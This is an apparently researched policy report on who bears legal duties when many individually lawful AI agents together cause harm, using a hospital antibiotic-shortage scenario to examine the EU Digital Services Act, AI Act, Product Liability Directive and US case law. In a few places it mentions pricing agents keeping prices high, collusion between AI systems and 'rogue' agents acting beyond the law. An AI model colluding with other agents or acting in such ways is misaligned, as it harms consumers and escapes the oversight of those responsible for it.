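The duty to assess systemic risks creates a different temptation, to write a reassuring report. The platform writes its own assessment and chooses and pays its auditor. The results have often been poor. Writing for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K notes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) that the Commission called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its services "incomplete and arbitrary".

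On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to put in place measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. Meta's first four annual reports had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged despite annual audits. This gives little reason to hope that an ordering platform would act on a pattern just because it had to record it.

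Regulators have also done little so far to combine what the platforms report. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of systemic risks under the DSA. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation. Collective harm that crosses from one platform to another would be easy to miss in such a document.

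Platforms also have a financial reason to be slow. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. If it was right, and if Europe's share of revenue from these ads matched its share of Meta's total revenue, roughly a quarter, these ads in Europe earned Meta about 2.5% of its worldwide turnover that year. The maximum fine of 6% would cancel out a little over two years of such revenue, so it is a real deterrent only if regulators act quickly.

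Fines under the DSA have been slow so far. The European Commission's list of enforcement steps, which runs to 6 November 2026, contains three. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and failures of transparency, not for systemic risks. Temu's €200 million fine came 19 months after the Commission opened its case, and AliExpress's came after 28 months. AliExpress was fined €550 million, the largest amount so far, for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products. It called the fine disproportionate, as Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*.

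The fines have led to some changes. In October 2026, the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will measure whether its safeguards work and study how sellers might manipulate its features, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission preliminarily found a further breach. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, reports that Temu's sanctions applied to individual stores, so a trader with several stores could keep selling through the others. An ordering platform that suspended accounts without checking who owned them would have the same weakness.

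None of this money goes to the people harmed. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform caused by breaching its duties, but they have to bring their own claims under national law. The tenth hospital would have to prove that it would have received some boxes if there had been a proper risk assessment.

### When a service knows about harm only in general

Since 2023, US courts have considered several times whether a service must pay damages because it knew people were using it to do harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had helped it by doing too little to stop this.

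The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and their algorithms recommended its videos the same way as any others. They had no special connection to the nightclub attack. The Court decided the case under an anti-terrorism law, without relying on Section 230, so the companies would have won even without immunity. It left open whether a company could be liable for more direct or systematic help.

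In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the service knew much more. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox over 163,000 notices in about two years, each identifying a subscriber's internet address, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that the companies argued Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

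All nine justices agreed to reverse the decision against Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or designed its service for that purpose. "Knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it" are not enough, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have left room for other kinds of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). The ruling may weaken the notice system, because a provider that wouldn't be liable anyway has less reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions.

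These decisions make it very hard to sue a US platform just for knowing in general terms that its users cause harm. Collective harm raises a further difficulty, because there may be no wrongdoer for the platform to have assisted. Some of Twitter's users were terrorists and some of Cox's were copyright infringers, whereas the ten hospitals all placed lawful orders.

A claim about the platform's own design avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on a user having done wrong. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the claim because the parents were suing over Snap's product, not anyone's post.

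In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Higher courts may decide that such claims are really about users' posts, or that the evidence of causation was too weak.

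If the verdict survives, general knowledge will matter more in design cases than it did for Twitter or Cox. A company that knows its features tend to cause harm may have to change them without waiting to learn who will be hurt. The tenth hospital could use this argument if the platform's own alert had set off the rush of orders, but its case would be much weaker if all ten agents had read the warning in a newspaper.

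### Objections to heavier duties

Free-speech advocates fear that broad duties will make platforms delete lawful speech to avoid liability. What happened after the 2018 exception to Section 230 supports that fear. Days after Congress passed it, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, although most of the ads had nothing to do with trafficking. In a 2021 review, the US Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

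The DSA's drafters tried to prevent over-removal. PPC Land points out that Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights, and so treats removing too much as a risk of its own. Critics reply that regulators still judge whether platforms have struck the right balance, and may press them to suppress opinions the regulators dislike. In a 2025 report on the DSA, Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee called the law a foreign censorship threat. The worry is reasonable because the law's list of systemic risks is vague, particularly on "civic discourse", but all the fines so far concern unsafe goods, misleading design and transparency.

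This objection is weak against a limit on antibiotic orders, which wouldn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion. It is stronger where agents exchange messages, as coding agents do on shared boards, because a platform trying to stop a bad habit from spreading might also delete honest warnings like the ones that slowed the spread in Vaid's experiments.

Heavier duties also cost money. In 2024 the Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million to fund its supervision of them in 2025, and several went to court over the fees, according to Kroet (2025). The total is less than half the 2026 budget of the US stock market's audit trail, although it leaves out what the companies spend on their own assessments, audits and moderators. A small firm might not be able to afford such work, and if it left the market, the largest platforms would have even less competition.

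Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users. The number of users is a fair guide to how much harm a social network could do, but a poor one for an ordering platform, which could supply every hospital in a country and have only a few hundred customers.

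## What does the EU AI Act ask of each layer?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives duties to the companies that make AI products and the organisations that use them. Most of these duties concern one product at a time, and the strictest probably don't cover an agent that buys antibiotics. But Article 82 lets an authority act against an AI system that is dangerous even though it meets every requirement, so it is the part of the Act best suited to collective harm.

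### The roles

The current text of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and supplies it under its own name. The model developer is a provider, and so is the firm that builds the purchasing agent on top of the model (the system provider). The hospitals are deployers. A hospital that built its own agent would also be a system provider, because the definition covers systems that an organisation develops for its own use.

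The Act has no role for platform operators. It often uses the word "operator", but to mean a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. The ordering platform would be one only if it supplied or used an AI system itself, for instance to write its shortage warnings.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, much as they do for toys or machines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that come from the same company as the model they run on, and of systems within very large online platforms. If an AI company sold the hospitals a purchasing agent running on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that company, while national authorities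 would still supervise the hospitals.

### Why many agents escape the strictest duties

An agent can trigger strict duties through what people use it for or through the model it runs on.

The use matters if the Act classes it as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two routes into this category. The first covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. The second covers systems intended for use in any of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples that include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

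Buying medicines is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common types of agent to the rules they trigger. The type closest to the hospitals' agents is an accounting agent that checks invoices against purchase orders and triggers payments. It becomes high-risk only if it also judges people's creditworthiness. The product route is unlikely to apply either, because an ordering agent is not normally part of a medical device.

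A general-purpose agent could be treated differently. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, such an agent is high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are allowed. So an office assistant that could also screen job applicants might be high-risk even if a hospital used it only to order antibiotics, while a specialised purchasing agent that placed the same order would not be. It would be odd for an authority's power to act on a shortage to depend on that difference.

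It is often unclear which of the Act's risk categories a use of AI belongs in. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% did not fit conclusively into any category.

The second set of duties applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the Act, this is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market or on society, and can spread widely through products built on the model. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, or if the Commission designates it. These duties fall on the model developer, not on the system provider or the hospital. An agent for a low-risk use that runs on a small model triggers neither set of duties. The Qwen model that ran a supply chain at low cost in the Beer Game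 is almost certainly below the threshold.

### When the duties start

The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had come out by then.

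That briefing says the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the amendments on 29 May 2026. This seems to be a mistake. According to the EU's Official Journal, Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council made its decision on 29 June, and the amendments were signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the text of its resolution, also dates the vote in Parliament to 16 June.

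A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A firm that regularly rebuilds its agent around a new AI model may lose the exemption quickly.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. So in December 2026, the model developer is the only one of the hospitals' suppliers that could already have substantial duties under the Act.

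### Designing and monitoring for interaction

Several of the duties for high-risk systems mention other systems or could apply to them. The 2026 amendments did not change Articles 15, 26 or 73, and changed Article 72 only slightly.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in the system or its surroundings, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems." This protects a system from problems around it but does much less to address problems the system causes for others. The requirement is best suited to feedback loops. In the Beer Game, for example, a more resilient factory agent would have smoothed out the erratic orders it received. The requirement applies poorly to the antibiotic shortage, because no agent made an error or received a faulty message.

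Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale, throughout the systems' lifetime, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that this monitoring should include analysis of interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This is the clearest reference to interaction in the high-risk rules. How much it would achieve depends on who supplies the agents. If one firm supplied all ten hospitals, it could compare their orders and find the pattern. With ten different suppliers, each would have data from only one hospital and could honestly report that its agent worked well.

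The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the guidance to ask every system provider to simulate what happens when many copies of its agent read the same warning. Providers could run this test without data from competitors, and it would have shown the crowding that Ezaki and colleagues found.

Deployers have lighter duties. Under Article 26, a hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor its agent and suspend it if it posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this as little more than passive observation. They also note that the Act requires providers to specify ways for humans to oversee a system but does not clearly require deployers to put complex ones in place. Better oversight inside the hospital wouldn't have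 helped much with the shortage, though, because the person overseeing the first hospital's agent would have seen a sensible order for 150 boxes.

Article 73 requires a system provider to report a serious incident if it finds a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A price rise alone would not normally qualify, but a death at the tenth hospital for lack of antibiotics might, because the link can be indirect.

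Even then, it is unclear who would have to report the death. All ten agents contributed to the shortage, but the definition refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", and an ordinary order may not look like an incident in the agent that placed it. The firm that supplied the first hospital might never hear about the patient. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a system provider must investigate a serious incident but has no specific duty to report the result, so a regulator could receive several reports without the details it needs to connect them.

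### What model developers must check

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, explains how to do this. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

Under the Code, a developer must consider coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems when it looks for systemic risks. But these are not among the four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, the developer first decides whether it meets the Act's criteria, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise as being specific to high-impact capabilities, having a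 significant effect on the EU market, and being able to spread at scale.

Collective harm could easily fail the first of these criteria. In the experiments on roads and prices, agents running on small or cheap models still crowded onto one road or kept prices high. A developer could fairly conclude that these problems are not specific to the most advanced models and therefore are not systemic risks under the Act. It could then omit crowding from its risk assessment, even if its model ran most of the agents in a market.

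Even if the developer treats collusion as a systemic risk, the Code suggests but does not require tools for identifying agents, rules for communication between them and ways to monitor incidents. It does require developers to test models as parts of larger systems, with tools and over sequences of actions. That is better than testing single answers, but a developer could meet the requirement by testing one agent at a time, which would not show how many agents behave together.

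Sources disagree about the Code's legal effect. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it gives a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume a company complies unless evidence shows otherwise. But recital 41 of the 2026 regulation states that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the European Parliament's research service agrees that only harmonised standards can do so. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. Developers can still show that they meet their obligations by relying on a code that the Commission considers adequate. Without the presumption, though, the AI Office has more freedom to ask a signatory why it never tested its model in groups.

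### Acting against a system that complies

Article 82 covers AI systems that meet the Act's requirements and put people at risk anyway. The European Commission's *Article 82* gives the current wording, which the 2026 amendments left alone. The procedure begins under Article 79, whose text is in RGPD's *Article 79*:

1. A national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
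2. The authority consults the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights.
3. If a high-risk system complies but still presents a risk, the authority must require the "relevant operator" to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, and it can set a deadline.
4. The provider or other operator must correct all the systems concerned that it has made available in the EU.
5. The government informs the Commission and the other member states. The Commission consults those involved and decides whether the measure was justified.

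Suppose the purchasing agents were high-risk and one firm had supplied all ten. After the first shortage, an authority could require that firm to make its agents order in stages during a warning. Unlike a court applying a negligence rule, the authority would not have to find that the firm or any hospital had been careless.

The authority's task is harder when there are several suppliers. Getting four hospitals to buy in stages would prevent the shortage, so one order would be enough if it were against a firm that supplies at least four. If no firm supplies more than three, the authority needs orders against at least two firms, and if every hospital has a different supplier, it needs orders against four.

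Each of those firms would have good grounds to object, because Article 82 refers to a system that presents a risk, and correcting one agent alone would not have prevented the shortage.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a system can present a risk without being sufficient to cause the harm. In the earlier example with an unknown stock, each hospital that ordered everything at once raised the chance of a shortage by ten percentage points. On this reading, each agent presents a risk that the authority can measure and tell the agent's provider to reduce. The argument seems sound, but Article 82 has no rule for a risk that depends on what other companies' products do, and a court might read the article more narrowly.

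The Act also limits which kinds of harm count. At the third step, the authority can consider risks to "other aspects of public interest protection", which is broad enough to cover the supply of medicines and perhaps fair prices. But the evaluation has to start with a suspected risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A medicine shortage meets that condition, but pricing agents that kept petrol expensive probably would not, even if they were high-risk.

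Another problem is that Article 82 lets the authority require changes only from the Act's "operators". These include system providers and deployers, so the authority could require changes from the firm that built the agents or from the hospitals. It could not make the ordering platform hold back large orders under that article, although that might be cheaper. The authority also has to notice the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues list extensive powers to inspect premises, demand documents and, under certain conditions, examine source code. But a thorough inspection of the agent would show that it works as intended, because the evidence of collective harm is in the platform's order records.

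The procedure is also too slow to stop a shortage that develops in an afternoon. It can help prevent the next one, but a careless correction could backfire, as warning every agent did in the commuting experiment. Sending the warning to only about a quarter of them worked much better. Article 82 requires a provider to correct all the systems concerned, but it does not say every copy must receive the same correction. An authority should test a proposed fix on a group of agents before ordering it.

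*Article 82* has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It probably has no effect yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. From then on, the AI Office will have the same power over the systems it supervises. If one AI company supplied both the model and the agent to hospitals across Europe, a single regulator could order the company to make a change at all of them and fine it if it refused.

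Companies may reasonably dislike a rule that exposes them to costly orders even when they fully comply. The Commission's review gives them some protection against arbitrary orders. But some uncertainty is hard to avoid, because a regulator that had to wait for a violation could not act when rule-following agents together cause harm.

### Does the Act regulate the wrong thing?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act ties its rules too closely to individual models and systems. It classifies a model mainly by its capabilities and a system by its intended use, but an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its permissions and the other agents around it. If a hospital doubled its agent's budget, or nine more hospitals started using the same agent, the Act would still classify the agent the same way.

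They also object that the Act often gives no role to the companies whose tools agents use, and relies on contracts to make them share information. The 2026 amendments weaken this objection a little. Under the amended Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access they will give, and can now be fined for breaking this rule. Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

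The ordering platform might count as a supplier of this kind, since the agents use its service to place orders. If so, the system provider could ask it for figures on total orders, which the provider would need to analyse interaction properly under Article 72. This is a generous reading. The agreement has to help the system provider meet its own obligations, and the platform could reply that taking orders from its customers' software does not make it a component of that software.

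The last part of their critique matters most for collective harm. When agents from different companies interact, no single company has enough information about the whole, and the Act gives nobody the job of assembling it. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body start by pooling what companies already report, though they doubt that the office has enough staff. Pooling would help with incidents that companies recognise and report, but it would do less for the shortage, which might not produce any reports.

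Nannini and colleagues argue instead that the Act already covers agents in principle. Legislators chose to regulate AI systems rather than particular designs so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the Act whenever the technology changed. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions autonomy, adaptation after deployment and influence on physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues see a provider's main task as listing everything its agent does, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. A provider that did this conscientiously would at least ask what happens to the wholesaler.

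The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also supports a broad reading. It includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so a provider can't ignore other agents. But misuse means using a system against its intended purpose, and the hospitals used their agents as intended.

A broad reading could make the existing duties considerably more useful, especially for a firm whose agents make up much of a market, but it can't make a purchasing agent high-risk or give a system provider its competitors' data. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also note that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The amendments that followed name agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but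 create no separate duties for it.

### Who would owe what to the ten hospitals?

The answer depends mostly on whether the purchasing agents are high-risk. A specialised agent probably isn't, but a general-purpose one might be.

| Party | If the agents are not high-risk | If they are, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Give information to firms that build on the model; if the model has systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk | The same, plus a written agreement with the system provider on information and access |
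| System provider | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Design for resilience, monitor agents after sale, report serious incidents, correct a risky system |
| Each hospital | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor its own agent, suspend it if it poses a risk |
| Platform operator | Nothing | Nothing, or possibly an agreement to share information |
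| National authority | No power under Article 82 | Evaluate the agents and order corrections |
| AI Office | Supervise the model developer | The same, and take the national authority's place towards a company that makes both model and agent |

Even if the agents were high-risk, nobody would have a clear duty to add up the ten orders before the boxes left the warehouse. The system provider comes closest to having this duty if it supplies most of the hospitals, but its monitoring is meant to improve the product over time, and the Act doesn't require it to watch orders minute by minute.

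The Act also does nothing to compensate the tenth hospital. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it gives people no right to sue over a breach, and in this case there may be no breach. Any fines the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget. The hospital would need a claim under another law, such as national negligence rules or the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

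## Can model developers own the outcome?

A model developer can change how thousands of agents behave at once, so it is well placed to prevent some collective harm. But it sees only part of the market, which makes it a poor choice to monitor for that harm. Current law would also rarely make the developer pay for the damage.

### The case for developers

If all ten hospitals' agents run on one model, its developer can train the model to order in stages during a warning, without any hospital having to act. Model updates already have effects on this scale. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that a new model version can substantially shift market shares among the products that agents buy.

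An article in Lawfare argues that developers are generally best placed to reduce the risks of their agents, because they choose the training data, the design and the safeguards. They can also spread the cost of harm among their customers through prices. A $100,000 loss would ruin some small firms, but split among 100,000 customers it is a dollar each.

Some lawyers think developers escape liability too easily. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law still has essential gaps, "especially for AI model developers". *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that a developer's training choices often contribute more to a harm than the deployer's choices do.

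These arguments work best when the model has a fault. Ordering 150 boxes during a shortage isn't a fault. A developer that trained its agents to hold back might also lose customers. Suppose the developer supplies four of the ten hospitals, and those four agents order only 100 boxes at first. Total orders come to exactly 1,300, so nobody goes short. But the six hospitals on other models get 50 spare boxes each, while the developer's customers get none. Those customers may then prefer a model that orders everything at once.

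### What developers can see

Developers look for patterns across their customers. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that groups conversations with its Claude models by topic so that staff don't have to read them individually. Clio helped uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. This is encouraging because collective harm also shows up only across accounts.

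Hilbert quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 630,000 people. But OpenAI knew what it was looking for, and the signs were in the conversations themselves. Harm would be harder to detect in agents' orders, because an order for 150 boxes of antibiotics looks like any other.

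A developer also can't see what happens outside its own service. Suppose five hospitals' agents run on its model, three on a rival's, and two on a model that the hospitals downloaded to their own servers. One of the five has a contract under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers, an arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to business customers. The developer can review orders from only four hospitals, or 600 of the 1,500 boxes. It would see no problem even if it knew that the wholesaler had 1,300 boxes, which it probably wouldn't. The failed delivery to the tenth hospital might appear only in that hospital's stock records, which the model never receives.

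Better cooperation between companies would help with some of this. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use the models, and that companies in the supply chain tend to keep what they know about risks confidential. Responsibility is harder to assign for downloaded models. Farrar (2026) notes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that no single organisation maintains or deploys every copy of a model that thousands of people have modified.

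### How alike are different companies' models?

A developer that supplies agents to half the hospitals needs to know how the other half's agents will react. If rival models behave much like its own, the developer is responsible for only part of their shared pattern and can fix only that part.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

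| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Avoid matching | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The last row is closest to the antibiotic shortage, where agents do better if they don't all act alike. Copies of one model still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did, and different models did so about twice as often as people. Copies of a developer's own model are therefore the bigger problem. These were 2025 models, and those that reasoned before answering were better at avoiding a match.

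The study also suggests a simple remedy. Two agents that each choose at random from ten options will match only 10% of the time, whatever model they run on. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, but they matched less often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. A developer could give its agents a proper random number generator and have each use it to decide whether to order now or wait. The developer could do this without seeing any hospital's orders.

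Different companies' models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

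Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The employers tended to reject the same applicants, even though none of them did anything unusual and they did not all use the same model.

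*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured shared errors among 38 models, correcting for questions with a tempting wrong answer that would fool almost any model. On its scale, 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 means the most possible. The study also measured the similarity of two models' writing by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. Pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.086. Choosing unlike models might therefore remove about half of the shared errors beyond chance, though the study did not test whether groups of unlike models perform better.

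Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer lost the vote too often.

Evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different companies often give very similar answers to creative prompts, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same in other languages. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) showed that 20–32% of answers with different ideas also passed the 2025 study's similarity threshold because they answered the same prompt. The original answers passed it two to three times as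 often, so some of the effect remains.

The most relevant experiment, in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), simulated 50 agents that each chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Given the same companies, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same one on the first day, which attracted up to 76% of requests. When all the agents ran on GPT, the three most popular companies ended up with 46% of requests. Splitting the agents among the three models reduced the top three's share only to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the agents each company's remaining capacity cut that share to 29%, but the platform operator decides whether to show it.

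Even when every agent used the same model, the outcome depended on which model it was. With all 20 companies on display, Gemini agents sent 51% of requests to the top three, while Claude agents never sent them more than 31%, however many companies were on display. A developer whose model dominates a market could do a lot of good by finding out what causes such a difference, but one with a small share can't do much alone. In the earlier cost example, changing the model was cheaper than the platform's own control only if the developer supplied more than 65% of the hospitals.

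### Can a model be defective because of what others did?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and DataGuidance's *EU* confirms that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that go on sale after that date.

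The directive covers only some losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Only individuals can claim, so a patient who became seriously ill for lack of antibiotics might have a case, but the tenth hospital would not. Drivers who overpaid for petrol because pricing agents kept prices high would not have a case either, because they lost only money.

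The patient would have to show a defect. Under the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that works exactly as its developer intended can still be defective, because its design may be unsafe. Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable ways that other products people are likely to use with the product, including connected ones, could affect it.

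The patient could argue that developers know from published experiments that agents crowd together after a warning, so a purchasing agent that ignores other agents is unsafe. The developer could reply that the rule on connected products concerns what other products do to its own. The other nine agents made the first agent's order more harmful to someone else but did nothing to the agent itself. The developer seems to have the better argument on that rule. The general test of safety gives the patient more room to argue, especially if one model ran most of the agents, because the crowding would then be a property of a single product.

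If the patient did prove a defect, the developer couldn't reduce what it owed by blaming the other agents, because under Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. But the developer would have other defences under Article 11. One exempts the maker of a component if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The model is a component of the purchasing agent, and another firm may have written the agent's ordering instructions.

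The European Commission withdrew the directive's planned companion, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the proposal.

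### US law and the White House's preference for lawsuits

The Next Web reports that American courts have barely begun to decide whether a model is a product, a service or something else. Hilbert describes one decision that treated a whole chatbot as a product, while most courts look at particular features. Agency law, which can make an employer liable for its employees' actions, works reasonably well against deployers, but whether it applies to the company that trained the model is unclear.

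In a US product case, the victim usually has to describe a safer design that would have prevented the harm. Here that design is an agent that orders in stages, but it would have prevented the harm only if at least four hospitals had used it. If no developer supplied that many hospitals, each could truthfully say that making its own model safer would have made no difference. US product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so it would do little about price rises.

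Since January 2026, companies that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend themselves under California law by saying that it caused the harm autonomously, according to Srinivasan (2026). She also points out that the debate assumes a single chain from developer to deployer to user. That assumption suits cases such as the one described in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), where a German court held Google liable for its own AI search summaries, but not cases involving ten agents from several suppliers.

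The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable under current law. Just Security's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) also calls for changes to the law.

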